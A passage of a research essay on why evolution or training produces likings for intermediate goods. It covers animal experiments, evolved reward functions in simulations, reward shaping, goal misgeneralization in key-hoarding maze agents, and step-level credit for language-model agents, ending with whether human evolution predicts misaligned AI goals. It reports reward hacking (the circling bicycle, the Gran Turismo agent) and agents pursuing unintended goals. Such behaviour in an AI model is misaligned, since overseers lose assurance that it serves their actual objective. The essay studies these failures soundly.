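None of these experiments measures how much an individual would know about a good's effect on fitness if it didn't like that good. Rats may want salt so strongly because sodium is vital, or because they would be slow to learn what cures a deficiency. Both explanations predict the same licking. In Nieboer's experiment, spending roughly doubled when people couldn't see the others' original scores before paying, but they lacked information about how they compared with others, not about how rank affects fitness.

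The closest evidence concerns how much rats copy each other. In *Use of social information by sodium- and protein-deficient rats*, Galef and Whiskin (2008) tested the prediction that animals rely more on others when they need a nutrient that is hard to identify. Rats easily recognise sodium but not protein. When choosing between two unfamiliar foods rich in both sodium and protein, protein-deprived rats were influenced significantly more by what other rats had recently eaten. In *Social learning of food preferences in 'dissatisfied' and 'uncertain' Norway rats*, Galef, Dudley and Whiskin (2008) likewise found that uncertain rats relied more on others.

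This shows that ignorance makes rats rely more on outside information, but it doesn't measure the strength of an inherited liking. It also shows that the theory can easily fit opposite results. If a rat's ability to recognise sodium counts as inherited information, Rayo and Robson's formula predicts that sodium-deprived rats should copy others more, which is the reverse of what happened. If the taste of a particular food counts as the rat's own observation, the formula predicts less copying. To test the theory properly, researchers would have to measure both kinds of information before looking at the behaviour.

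Experimenters could use Holman's method to do this in rats. For each of several nutrients, they would give deficient rats a new flavour, put the nutrient directly into their stomachs and count how many pairings the rats need before they prefer the flavour. The count would measure how hard the nutrient is to learn about without any inherited taste for it. The experimenters would then let other rats taste the nutrient during their first deficiency and measure how hard those rats worked for it. Among nutrients whose absence does equal harm, the hardest to learn about should appeal most. But few nutrients have a distinctive taste, so the comparison would include only a handful of cases.

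An experiment on evolving fruit flies could vary value and ignorance independently. Suppose females choose between laying eggs on blue food or plain food, and the experimenters control how many offspring survive on each. Blue food is better on average, but the difference varies from day to day, and sometimes plain food is better. A smell indicates how good the blue food is that day. In some populations the smell is accurate, with an error variance a quarter of the variance in the true difference, and in others it is poor, with an error variance four times as large.

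If the true difference and the error are both normally distributed and the flies treat the smell as accurate, the best liking for blue food is its average advantage multiplied by the ratio of these variances. The table gives that liking in percentage points of offspring survival.

| Average advantage of blue food | Accurate smell | Poor smell |
|---|---|---|
| 5 points | 1.25 | 20 |
| 10 points | 2.5 | 40 |

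The two columns would be the same if only value mattered, and the two rows would be the same if only ignorance mattered. Flies might also evolve to pay less attention to a poor smell. If they discounted each smell in proportion to its reliability, the liking would still be four times as strong with the poor smell, rather than sixteen times.

After a few dozen generations, the experimenters would raise flies from every population under identical conditions, without blue food. They would then offer these flies both foods without the smell and add bitter quinine to the blue food until the flies chose each equally often. The more quinine this took, the stronger the inherited preference. The flies' choices would show whether ignorance had strengthened this preference, but not whether the flies had inherited a liking or a belief.

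Such an experiment is practical. Aimee Dunlap and David Stephens bred fruit flies for 30 generations, varying how reliable experience was and how predictable the best action was. Some patterns of change favoured learning and others selected against it. They were studying when learning evolves, so a test of the claim about ignorance would also have to vary the stakes and measure how strong the unlearned preferences become.

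## Do simulated creatures evolve likings for intermediate goods?

In a simulation, researchers can create one creature that wants only fitness and another that also wants something that leads to fitness, then see which does better. They can't make this comparison with rats or fruit flies.

Most of these simulations have two loops. In the inner loop, a creature inherits a reward function and learns during its life to get as much reward as it can. In the outer loop, selection changes the reward function between generations. *Mimicking Evolution with Reinforcement Learning* (Abrantes, Abrantes and Oliehoek, 2020) describes learning as the fast process and evolution as the slow one. Korb and Brumley's simulation included only evolution.

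David Ackley and Michael Littman introduced the design in 1991. Their creatures inherited two neural networks. One evaluated the creature's situation and stayed fixed for life. The other chose actions, and the creature learned by adjusting this network to favour actions that led to situations the first network rated highly.

### Inherited reward and learned value

Suppose a creature's only inherited reward is 1 for eating. It finds food in the north-east corner of its world and comes to value the squares on the way there. If it discounts the future by 1% per step, a square five steps from the food is worth about 0.95 to it. This is a *learned value*, a prediction of future reward. If the food moves, the value of those squares fades, but the reward for eating stays the same.

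An inherited reward for an intermediate good corresponds to liking it for its own sake, and a learned value corresponds to wanting it for what it brings. In *Where Do Rewards Come From?*, Singh, Lewis and Barto (2009) let selection choose only the inherited rewards and left each creature to learn the values. According to them, Ackley and Littman had directly evolved something closer to learned values.

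### A dislike of thirst

In the first experiment, a creature lives for 75,000 time steps on a 6-by-6 grid, with food in one corner and water in another. Its fitness rises by one for every step on which it isn't hungry, so food stands in for offspring. Water is the intermediate good, because drinking doesn't itself raise fitness but a thirsty creature can't eat. After a drink, thirst returns with a 10% chance at each step. The locations of food and water differ between creatures but stay fixed during each life.

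In the outer loop, Singh and colleagues tried 3,240 reward functions and measured the average fitness of creatures that learned from each one. Each function gave a number between −1 and 1 to every combination of hunger and thirst. The loop did not simulate births or mutations.

The best reward function gave −0.05 for being both hungry and thirsty and −0.01 for being hungry but not thirsty, so the creature disliked thirst in its own right. Every function that beat the best fitness-based reward included a penalty for thirst. The ideal penalty was about 0.04, and fitness fell sharply when the penalty was larger or smaller. Creatures that cared too much about thirst drank so often that they ate too little.

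Some differences between reward functions had causes other than likings for intermediate goods. A reward function that gave zero for hunger and a positive number for eating did very badly. One that gave a small penalty for hunger did much better, although both depended only on fitness. The penalty probably helps by making the creature explore more. The creature's predictions all start close to zero, so a small penalty at each hungry step soon makes the actions it has tried look worse than those it hasn't. Singh and colleagues therefore compared their best reward function with the best fitness-based one, which already had this advantage.

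### Opening boxes before there is any food

In the second experiment, the grid has two boxes in randomly chosen corners. Food is available only inside a closed box, and once the creature opens the box, the food escapes unless the creature eats it at the next step. Each meal adds one to fitness. In one version, the creature lives for 10,000 steps and food is available throughout. In the other, it lives for 20,000 steps and the boxes are empty for the first half.

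Singh, Lewis and Barto searched 54,000 reward functions and returned to the experiment in a 2010 paper with Jonathan Sorg, *Intrinsically Motivated Reinforcement Learning*. In the version with empty boxes, the best function gave a reward of −0.05 for most hungry states but only −0.01 when a box was half open, which made opening boxes attractive. The creature spent the first half of its life opening empty boxes. When food appeared, it already knew how to open them and began eating at close to its full rate. A creature with the best fitness-based reward still had to learn that opening boxes led to food.

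Of their experiments, this one is closest to the economists' argument. For 10,000 steps, a creature cannot learn from experience that boxes will matter. But they will matter to every creature, so selection can build this into the reward function. Each creature still has to learn where its own boxes are.

But the reward for opening boxes also compensates for the creature's crude way of learning. The creature stores a score for each action in each situation, and these scores are of little use until something rewarding happens. By contrast, the thirsty rats in George Wolf's experiments learned which lever gave them sodium before they needed any. A simulated creature that could learn about its surroundings without a reward would probably benefit less from liking boxes.

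### Too short a life to learn to fish

Sometimes a creature could learn the route to a larger payoff but won't live long enough to benefit. Sorg (2011), in *The Optimal Reward Problem*, studied this case on another grid, with endless worms in one corner and endless fish in another. A fish adds 1 to fitness, 25 times as much as a worm. To eat a fish, the creature must pick up a worm, carry it around several barriers without eating it, and use it as bait.

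Sorg varied the creatures' lifespan from 1,000 to 50,000 steps and searched for the best rewards at each lifespan. A creature with suitable rewards needs about 12,000 steps to learn to fish.

| Length of life (steps) | Best reward for eating worms | Best reward for eating fish | What the creature mostly eats |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to 12,000 | Slightly positive | Zero | Worms |
| 12,000 to 25,000 | Strongly positive | Strongly negative | Worms |
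| 26,000 or more | Strongly negative | Strongly positive | Fish |

A rough calculation shows why the switch comes so late. A creature that eats a worm at every step gains 1,040 over 26,000 steps. If another creature gains nothing for 12,000 steps while it learns to fish, it then has to catch a fish every 13 or 14 steps to match that total.

In the middle row, the creature has time to learn to fish but not enough time left to make learning worthwhile. Selection would favour a strong dislike of fish, the more valuable food, because it keeps the creature from wasting its life on fishing. This contradicts the view that the strongest likings are always for the goods that add most to fitness. In longer lives, the strongest liking is for fish, as that view predicts, and a dislike of worms stops the creature from eating its bait.

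Sorg also tested rewards that kept the true difference in fitness between fish and worms, with the best constant added to both. Creatures with these rewards switched to fish only when they lived for at least about 40,000 steps. In lives that long or longer, creatures with the best rewards gained the equivalent of about 450 more fish than they did. In lives of up to 25,000 steps, the advantage was small.

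Exploration also affected whether fishing was worthwhile. The creature chose a random action 10% of the time, and any random bite on the way to the fish could use up the bait. When Sorg made random actions more common, the creature had to live longer for fishing to be worthwhile.

Sorg calls the benefit that limited learners get from separate rewards the computational analogue of Samuelson and Swinkels's idea. The analogy is loose here. A creature that gets the true rewards finds out how valuable fish are as soon as it eats one, but it lacks the skill to get them and enough time to use that skill. The grid is also the same in every life, so selection could in principle build in the whole route, leaving the creature nothing to learn.

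### A taste for novelty

In one experiment in the 2010 paper, the best reward has even less to do with knowing what causes fitness. A bird searches for worms at the ends of three short corridors and can't see a worm until it gets there. Whenever it eats one, another appears at the end of a different corridor. Fitness is the number of worms it eats in 10,000 steps.

The bird plans its moves using what it has learned, but it doesn't remember which corridors it has checked since its last meal. Singh and colleagues could reward it for eating, for doing something it hadn't recently done in the same place, or for both.

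| Reward | Average number of worms eaten |
|---|---|
| Eating only | 1.1 |
| None, so the bird moves at random | 60.5 |
| Mostly novelty, with some weight on eating | 408.7 |

The simulated bird that wanted only worms did far worse than one that moved at random. It kept expecting food where it had found some before, and usually got stuck. With a taste for novelty, it checked the corridors in turn.

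The taste for novelty made up for the bird's poor memory. It didn't teach the bird that worms were good, because the bird already had a reward for eating. Sorg, Singh and Lewis (2010), in *Internal Rewards Mitigate Agent Boundedness*, used longer runs in the same environment to compare this bird with one that kept track of the corridors it had checked. The bird with the better memory ate about 115 worms per 1,000 steps, and the one with a taste for novelty ate about 75.

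Sorg, Singh and Lewis also varied how far ahead the bird could plan, this time letting it see the worm. A bird that couldn't plan at all moved at random whatever its rewards. At intermediate planning depths, a taste for novelty helped a great deal, sometimes as much as planning two steps further ahead. With eight steps of planning, the bird could find a route to the worm from anywhere on the grid, and no other reward could do better than a liking for worms alone.

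This comes close to the benchmark of the fully informed individual, who needs no direct likings. But Sorg and colleagues varied how far ahead the bird could plan, and at every depth it knew equally well that eating worms was the goal.

All these experiments compared reward functions the researchers had listed in advance. In *Strong Mitigation*, Bratman, Singh and colleagues describe the earlier results as "weak mitigation" of limited computing power, meaning that some reward functions help a learner with that limit. That doesn't settle whether selection can find them. *Genetic Programming for Reward Function Search* provides some evidence that it can. Its evolutionary search over programs that compute rewards found some that improved learning compared with the task's natural reward.

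### Births and deaths without a fitness score

A more realistic outer loop has no score. In *Evolution of Rewards for Food and Motor Action by Simulating Birth and Death*, Kanagawa and Doya (2024) put 50 creatures in a two-dimensional world where food gives them energy and movement uses it up. Creatures with more energy are more likely to reproduce and less likely to die. Each newborn gets 40% of its parent's energy and a slightly altered copy of its parent's reward function, but has to learn how to behave from scratch.

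The reward function has two inherited weights, one for eating and one for movement, and both start near zero. Kanagawa and Doya ran the simulation five times, for 300 to 400 generations each. In every run, the weight for eating became positive in nearly all the creatures, and it usually exceeded 4 out of a maximum of 10. Mutation alone would have spread the weights in both directions, so selection must have favoured a liking for food.

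The reward for movement settled at a slightly negative value in three runs, as one would expect when movement uses energy. In the other two it was strongly positive, although moving at full force more than triples a creature's energy use. Kanagawa and Doya suggest that a liking for movement helps newborns explore before they have found any food, but becomes wasteful once they know how to forage. When the food supply moved regularly from corner to corner, the reward for movement was mostly negative in all five runs.

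Hardly any likings evolved where food was plentiful. In a smaller world with the same food supply, the reward for food stayed low and the reward for movement showed no clear trend. The creatures could get enough to eat regardless of what they found rewarding, so selection had little effect on their likings.

Living in the smaller world also gave creatures much more time to learn.

| | Standard world | Smaller world |
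|---|---|---|
| Average life (steps) | 6,310 | 120,668 |
| Approximate number of meals in an average life | 6 | 540 |
| Approximate number of times the creature updates its behaviour | 6 | 118 |

The results therefore can't show whether likings evolved in the standard world because food was scarce or because lives were short.

Kanagawa and Doya then added a second kind of food. When this food contained a fifth of the usual energy, the reward for eating it ranged from negative to positive, while the reward for ordinary food stayed strongly positive. Disliking poor food might help creatures by leaving them free to look for better food. But when the second food was a poison that drained energy, most runs still produced a positive reward for eating it. Creatures in this world can learn to avoid poison only if they inherit a dislike of it, because losing energy doesn't reduce their reward. Selection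 therefore set the reward for the second food less reliably than the more important reward for ordinary food.

The simulated creatures could inherit rewards only for eating and moving, so they never competed with creatures that valued reproduction. Abrantes and colleagues instead rewarded their learners directly for the survival and reproduction of their genes. In two simple environments, these learners survived and reproduced better than those from a leading evolutionary algorithm. Abrantes and colleagues admit that such a reward is possible only in a simulation, because it comes from outside the creature and is "given by God". They didn't compare it with evolved likings for food, so neither study shows whether liking food is better than wanting offspring.

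### Fear, and safety in numbers

In *Evolution of Fear and Social Rewards in Prey-Predator Relationship*, Kanagawa and Doya (2025) added predators to a similar world. Both species inherited rewards for eating, moving, seeing prey and seeing predators, and the weights on these rewards again started near zero. The prey went through almost 500 generations and the predators through about 50.

Both species evolved a strong liking for eating. Prey often evolved a negative reward for seeing predators, which Kanagawa and Doya interpret as fear. But in two of the five runs, most prey found the sight of predators rewarding. Those prey also strongly liked the sight of each other, and staying in groups may have protected them well enough that they didn't need fear.

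Both strategies could exist in the same population. In one run, the prey split into two lineages about halfway through. One formed larger groups, and the other was more solitary but turned away from predators more sharply. The second, more fearful lineage overtook the first in number between 8 and 9 million steps. When creatures affect each other, selection needn't lead to a single best liking.

Predators with larger mouths, which caught prey more easily, made the prey more fearful and more sociable. This fits the idea that more dangerous things cause stronger fear, but it doesn't test the effect of ignorance, because the prey knew equally little about predators at birth in every version of the simulation.

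In another version, Kanagawa and Doya replaced the predators with fixed pitfalls. Touching a pitfall drained 10 units of energy from prey that normally live on 10 to 20. The prey did not evolve a fear of pitfalls. Kanagawa and Doya conclude that active hunters may be the main reason fear exists.

Learning doesn't explain the difference between pitfalls and predators. Creatures survive falling into a pitfall, but here too, losing energy brings no penalty, so those without an inherited dislike of pitfalls have almost no way to learn to avoid them. Such a dislike should therefore evolve, according to the argument from missing information. Perhaps pitfalls did too little harm overall for selection to act on. Pitfalls also differ from predators in several ways at once, since they don't move, kill outright or evolve, so we can't tell from the comparison which difference matters.

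Inherited rewards might also be only a stage in a species' evolution. *Breaching the Bottleneck* (2024) proposes that learning from rewards first lets a species discover what is worth learning. Mutations then gradually let other information guide learning directly, and the species depends less on rewards. If so, some likings could weaken even if the facts behind them stayed the same.

### Separating ignorance from other limits

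The simulations show that a limited learner can gain a great deal from inherited rewards for things that merely lead to fitness, though they don't show that it gains because it is ignorant of causes. The creature that dislikes thirst is born without knowing that drinking makes eating possible, but it also learns slowly, explores partly at random and has a limited life. The researchers also chose what it could be rewarded for, and they didn't include, for instance, reaching the corner where the water is.

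Singh and colleagues say that a major function of such rewards is to make up for the learner's limits, including a short life. This claim is broader than Samuelson and Swinkels's, and the taste for novelty supports only the broader claim.

A control run could separate the effect of ignorance from the effects of the other limits by changing only what the creatures know at birth. It could use the world with food and water, but with creatures that plan ahead using a model of their surroundings. Half would be born knowing that thirst prevents eating and that drinking ends thirst, while the other half would have to learn this. Neither group would know where the food and water were. Both would have the same lifespan, way of exploring and list of possible rewards, including a reward for fitness alone.

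The researchers would then search for the best reward function in each group.

| | Creatures that must learn the rule | Creatures born knowing the rule |
|---|---|---|
| If the dislike of thirst replaces missing knowledge of causes | It raises fitness | It doesn't raise fitness |
| If it makes up for poor exploration or another shared limit | It raises fitness | It raises fitness about as much |

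The creatures would have to plan all the way from the water to the next meal. Otherwise even the informed ones could gain from disliking thirst, just as the short-sighted birds gained from liking novelty. The list should also include a reward for something useless, such as visiting an empty corner. If that reward helped as much as a dislike of thirst, the benefit would come from moving around more rather than from anything to do with water.

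Repeating the run with different lifespans would show how much time matters. Ignorance and a short life are hard to separate completely, because a short life is one reason a creature stays ignorant. But if missing knowledge explains the dislike of thirst, the dislike should help uninformed creatures less the longer they live, because they have more time to discover the rule.

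## When should a machine learner be rewarded for subgoals?

Suppose a program has to make 20 choices in a row, each between two options, and gets a reward only if all 20 are right. If it chooses at random, it succeeds about once in a million attempts (2²⁰ is 1,048,576). Every other attempt earns zero, so the reward doesn't distinguish an attempt with 19 right choices from one with none.

Suppose the program's designer adds a reward after the tenth choice if the first ten are right. Random choices earn this reward about once in 1,024 attempts. A learner that then repeats those ten choices needs about 1,024 more attempts to find the rest. The extra reward cuts the search from about a million attempts to about 2,000. With a reward after every right choice, the learner makes at most 20 mistakes, because each mistake reveals the right option.

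*Subgoal rewards* are rewards that a designer adds for intermediate steps toward the final objective. The designer is in a similar position to nature in the economists' models, because the designer knows that a step helps and the learner can't trace the step to the final objective. Unlike nature, a designer can watch the learner and change the reward during training.

A subgoal reward can help a learner find sooner what it would have found anyway. In the 20-choice task, the halfway reward only saves time, because a computer can easily make a million attempts. A subgoal reward can also provide guidance that the learner would never discover on its own. With 100 choices, a computer making a billion random attempts per second would need about 40 trillion years to succeed.

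Rewarding subgoals can speed up learning, but it isn't always necessary. *The Reward Problem* (Mathewson, 2024) describes how OpenAI trained a program to play the team video game Dota. Experts on the game chose rewards for things they thought led to winning. When OpenAI rewarded a program only for winning and penalised it for losing, it learned about ten times more slowly and stalled for a while midway. But it did learn, so the extra rewards seem mainly to have saved time. The program that mastered the board game Go needed no subgoal rewards. It got +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and nothing before the end, but it could also search ahead through possible moves.

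### The bicycle that went in circles

Researchers still cite an early attempt to reward progress that went wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained a program to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. They rewarded it for riding towards the goal but didn't penalise it for riding away. The program rode around its starting point in circles with a radius of 20–50 metres, collecting a reward on the half of each lap that brought it closer to the goal.

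Klassen (2016) illustrates the mistake with a small numerical example in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, lecture slides on a 1999 paper of the same name. A bicycle moves along a short row of positions. It loses 1 point for each step and gains 100 for reaching the goal. The table shows what it gains or loses by taking one step forward and one step back.

| Reward for progress | Step forward | Step back | Round trip |
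|---|---|---|---|
| None | −1 | −1 | −2 |
| +3 for a step forward | +2 | −1 | +1 |
| +3 for a step forward, −3 for a step back | +2 | −4 | −2 |

In the second row, the bicycle gains 1 on every round trip, so it scores higher by going back and forth forever than by finishing. In the last row, it loses the bonus whenever it retreats, so a round trip lowers its score by as much as it would with no bonus.

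### The shaping theorem

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999) turned this remedy into a general rule. The designer gives each situation *s* a number Φ(*s*), called its potential, which is usually higher the closer the situation is to the goal. When the learner moves from *s* to *s*′, it gets an extra reward of

γΦ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*).

Here γ is the discount factor, a number between 0 and 1 that sets how much a reward is worth if it comes one step later. Ng and colleagues proved that this bonus never changes the best policy (the rule for what to do in each situation), even if the designer chooses a bad potential.

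To see why, add up the bonuses along a path. The first step brings γΦ(*s*₁) − Φ(*s*₀). The second step brings γΦ(*s*₂) − Φ(*s*₁), which the learner discounts to γ²Φ(*s*₂) − γΦ(*s*₁). The two terms with Φ(*s*₁) cancel, and the same happens at every later step, so after *n* steps the total is

γⁿΦ(*s*ₙ) − Φ(*s*₀).

If the task ends in a situation with a potential of zero, or goes on so long that γⁿ is almost zero, only −Φ(*s*₀) remains. That amount depends only on where the learner starts, so it can't make one policy better than another.

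The rule works for subgoals too. In one of the paper's test tasks, a program must pick up four flags in order and then go to a goal. The potential rises by the same amount with each flag. If the designer estimates that the direct route to the goal takes 40 steps, and there is no discounting, the formula in Klassen's slides gives a bonus of 8 for each flag and 4 for the goal. These bonuses add up to 36 on every successful route, so the learner gets some of its reward earlier but can't earn more by taking a detour.

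*Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that any other change to the reward, apart from rescaling it, may make a worse policy look best unless the designer knows more about the task.

The theorem protects the main reward even if that reward is wrong. Mathewson describes how researchers at Sony rewarded a program for progress around the track in the racing game Gran Turismo. The program learned to follow a fast opponent and keep collecting the reward instead of risking a crash by overtaking. The researchers had to add a reward for overtaking, because progress was not quite what they wanted.

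### Why a direct liking breaks the rule

A potential-based bonus is more like an inherited belief than a liking. Wiewiora, in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, compared a learner that receives the bonus with one that receives no bonus but starts with the potential as its estimate of how good each situation is. Both learners make the same updates throughout. Experience can correct a misleading potential. Niekum (2010) writes in *Evolved Intrinsic Reward Functions for Reinforcement Learning* that such rewards can be "learned away".

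When the aim is to save time, a designer wants the learner to get a useful hint and still end up pursuing the original objective.

The likings in the evolutionary models are meant to change what the individual does. A potential-based version of a liking of 0.1 for steak would give the individual 0.1 for eating it and take 0.1 away later. An individual that counted both amounts would choose as if it had no liking for steak, however badly it misjudged the steak, because the two amounts cancel on every path it could imagine.

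Niekum therefore distinguishes shaping from searching for rewards that define a new problem, whose solution is closely related to the original one but easier to learn. The simulated creatures' dislike of thirst redefined their problem in this way.

### Learners that stay limited

Sorg argues in the 2011 thesis that a designer gains by giving a learner a goal different from the designer's own only if the learner is limited in some way. An unlimited learner with the designer's own goal already does as well as possible, so no other reward can improve its results. For the same reason, the fully informed individual in Samuelson and Swinkels's model doesn't need to value things like food or sex for their own sake.

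Some of a learner's limits remain however long it learns. In one of Sorg's experiments, a simulated bird eats worms that appear alternately in two corners of a grid. A dark room in the middle covers two squares, and the bird can't tell which of the two it is in. It predicts the result of each move from its current observation alone, so its predictions about the room stay wrong. With a reward only for eating, the bird kept entering the room and leaving by the side it had entered, because it expected to come out sometimes on the other side.

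In a second world, the dark room is replaced by a fan that blows the bird away from the worm. The bird's model can't represent the link between the worm's position and the wind, so the bird keeps trying to push past the fan.

| Worms eaten per 1,000 steps | Dark room | Fan |
|---|---|---|
| Random movement | 4.4 | 1.8 |
| Reward for eating only | 13.8 | 33.5 |
| Best reward that Sorg found | 89.5 | 80.6 |
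| Best route that avoids the problem area | 90.3 | 82.6 |

In both worlds, the best reward included a strong penalty for visiting places where the bird's predictions had recently failed and a small bonus for trying actions it had rarely tried. The bird learned to stay away from the room without ever finding out what was wrong with it. The penalty creates a direct dislike rather than rewarding a subgoal, and it makes up for knowledge the bird can't acquire. When Sorg rounded off the weights, a single reward function worked about equally well in both worlds.

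A potential-based bonus can sometimes make up for a lasting limit too. Sorg proves that when a program plans a fixed number of steps ahead, such a bonus has the same effect as adding an estimate of what will happen after the plan ends. For example, a chess program that looks only five moves ahead can use such an estimate to judge the position it expects to reach. If the program calculates everything within those five moves exactly, the right potential fully makes up for the five-move limit.

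The potential may not be enough if the program also makes mistakes within its plan, for example because it samples only a few of the possible futures. The bonus depends on where a plan starts and ends, so two plans that lead from the same position to the same result get the same bonus, even if the program consistently misjudges one of them. A reward without the potential-based restriction can treat the two plans differently, and Sorg found that such rewards could do better for these programs.

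A designer who expects the learner to eventually master the task should therefore prefer a potential-based bonus, because a badly chosen one will at worst waste time. For a learner with a lasting limit, a reward that changes its choices may work much better, but the designer has to fit that reward to the particular learner, including how long it will live, as in Sorg's fishing experiment. If the learner later gains the knowledge that the reward was meant to replace, it may count the same information twice, like the animal that stored too much fat. The designer should then weaken or remove the reward.

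### The agents that hoarded keys

Learners can also come to pursue a subgoal that nobody rewarded. In the best-known case, from *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent in mazes with keys and chests. They rewarded the agent only for opening chests, and opening each chest used up one key. The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys, so it was nearly always worth fetching another key.

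Langosco and colleagues then put the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests. It made detours to collect every key before opening the last chest, although half the keys were useless. Occasionally it spent the rest of the episode trying to reach the pictures of keys it had collected, which the game displayed in a corner of the screen.

The designers had rewarded only the final objective, so the behaviour did not come from a badly designed subgoal reward. The agent acted as if it had come to value keys, an intermediate good, for their own sake. Langosco and colleagues suggest that it learned to pursue keys because they were more frequent than rewards and usually led to them. They compare this with people, who tend to care more about food or love than about how many descendants they have. The evidence is only behavioural, and they acknowledge that some other goal might explain the same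 behaviour.

Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, measured how much of the training must penalise such mistakes to prevent them. In their version, most training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and a few had 10 keys and 3 chests. Only the second kind clearly penalises an agent for collecting too many keys. With standard training, agents kept doing so unless at least about 10% of the mazes were of the second kind. The threshold was about 1% in another task, where a simulated mouse had to learn to look for cheese rather than the dish it usually lay on.

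Part of their explanation is that training never finds the perfect policy and may well stop before it removes a small loss. If only one maze in a hundred distinguishes the right goal from the wrong one, an agent that always pursues the wrong goal loses at most 1% of the possible score.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tried to fix this by training the agent mostly on mazes where it falls furthest short of the best possible score. If the agent hoards keys, those will tend to be the mazes with too many keys, so it will see more of them. They proved that an ideal version of this method prevents the mistake, and the practical versions usually helped. In a task where the cheese was nearly always in one corner of the maze, the practical versions worked when only 1% of the original mazes had the cheese elsewhere, while standard training needed about 10%.

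In the keys and chests mazes, however, one version of the method did worse than standard training because it used the agent's best score so far as its estimate of the best possible score. Agents rarely did well by chance in mazes with few chests, so these estimates were too low. When the researchers calculated the best possible scores exactly, the same method worked even when very few of the original mazes had surplus keys. All of this assumes that designers can create the revealing situations and give the right reward in them, which is easy in a maze but much harder in most of the tasks people want AI systems to do.

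### Rewards for each step of a long task

Companies that train language models to act as agents now face the 20-choice problem in practice. Such an agent may search the web, run programs and read the results over many turns before anyone can tell whether it has succeeded. According to the survey *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a single reward at the end gives sparser and noisier information about each step as tasks get longer. The survey describes assigning credit to individual steps as the central technical problem in this field.

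*ProCAP* (2026) describes a problem with a widely used training method and proposes one solution. In this method, the model attempts the same task several times, and each attempt gets credit according to how its result compares with the group's average. If two of eight attempts succeed, each success gets a credit of about +1.7 standard deviations and each failure about −0.6. Every turn within an attempt gets the same credit, so training encourages harmful turns in successful attempts and discourages useful turns in failed ones.

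If all eight attempts fail, each gets a credit of zero and the model learns nothing from them. With random choices in the 20-choice task, only about one group in 131,000 would include a success.

Researchers have proposed many methods for assigning credit to individual turns. *The Horizon Gap* notes that nearly all try to avoid asking people to label each step. The methods use different sources of information, which affects what they can be used for.

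Some methods score individual steps using only final results. One earlier method, mentioned in *TRACE* (2026), estimates how good a step is by continuing from it many times and checking the outcomes. Another, ITPO, calculates a reward for each turn from changes in the model's own probabilities. The survey *From Reasoning to Agentic* (2026) reports that ITPO is competitive with separately trained evaluators and needs only a fraction of the computation. Such methods help a model make better use of results it already has, so they mainly save time. *Co-Evolution of Policy and Internal Reward for Language Agents* (2026) likewise observes that much of the recent work only improves how an external reward is spread over the steps.

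Other methods bring in outside knowledge. In one called TARL, a language model judges each turn that another model takes during training. *From Reasoning to Agentic* reports that TARL beat strong alternatives on τ-bench, a test of how well agents use tools while dealing with a customer. The judge may credit a useful turn even when every attempt fails. This is closer to the case where a designer knows that a step helps and the learner can't find that out.

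It also brings back the risk in the bicycle example. If the judge gives high marks to turns that merely look like progress, the agent can learn to produce more of them. To limit this distortion, *ProCAP* leaves the reward for the final result unchanged and requires the credits for turns to average zero. *TRACE* also keeps the final reward and adds feedback on turns to it. These precautions have a similar aim to the shaping theorem, but they don't guarantee that the best policy stays the same, because credits that average zero can still favour the wrong turns.

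A higher benchmark score also can't show whether an agent has started to pursue the steps for their own sake. To find out, researchers would have to test it where a usual step no longer helps, as Langosco and colleagues did with surplus keys. For instance, if an agent has learned to search before answering, they could give it tasks that already include all the information it needs and count how often it searches anyway.

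### Does human evolution predict what AI systems will want?

People who worry about advanced AI have compared its training to evolution since at least 2016. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that selection favoured only reproduction, yet produced people who enjoy calorie-free sweeteners and use contraception. They argue that training an AI system to meet an objective could similarly produce a system that wants other things, which coincided with meeting that objective during training.

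Critics answer that evolution and AI training work differently. Selection could change only genomes, and a genome can't specify everything a brain will learn. Selection could therefore influence behaviour only indirectly, for example through likings, and the rest depended on experience. AI training repeatedly and directly adjusts the network that produces the behaviour. On this view, training is more like learning within a single life than like evolution.

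People ended up wanting things other than descendants, but that alone doesn't make the argument from human tastes work. Training must also allow several goals that produce nearly the same behaviour, the system must settle on a wrong one, and the difference must matter later. The agents that hoarded keys met all of these conditions on a small scale.

If people value food and sex for their own sake because their ancestors couldn't know how these affected reproduction, the comparison with machines is strongest for a learner whose goals form before it understands its objective, as the key-hoarding agent's did. A modern language model has usually absorbed a lot of text about what people want before anyone rewards it for completing tasks, so it needs a substitute for that knowledge less than early humans needed one for knowledge of nutrition. But a system can know what an objective is without wanting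 it, just as men with vasectomies still want sex even though they know it won't lead to children.

The critics' argument requires that adjusting a system directly shapes its goals and not just its behaviour during training. If two systems behave identically in every training situation, they get identical rewards, so the rewards can't favour the one with the right goal. Langosco and colleagues adjusted their agent's network directly, and it still hoarded keys. Learning within a single life can also produce new likings, as when a dog comes to love the rattle of its food tin. The argument therefore also requires either enough training situations in which the right and wrong goals lead to different behaviour, or a learning process that tends to settle on the right goal without them.

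They have a better case about what happens once a learner knows more. In Samuelson and Swinkels's main example, suddenly correcting a mistaken belief does harm if the old liking remains. But if the individual's estimate improves gradually and its liking weakens to match, its success rate rises throughout. Training makes small changes to a whole network at once, so it could follow a path like this, but only if the training tasks still included the close decisions in which the old liking leads to mistakes.

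Unlike natural selection, designers can look for such decisions on purpose. Human tastes give no way to estimate how many decisions designers need to find, so the estimate has to come from experiments on AI systems.
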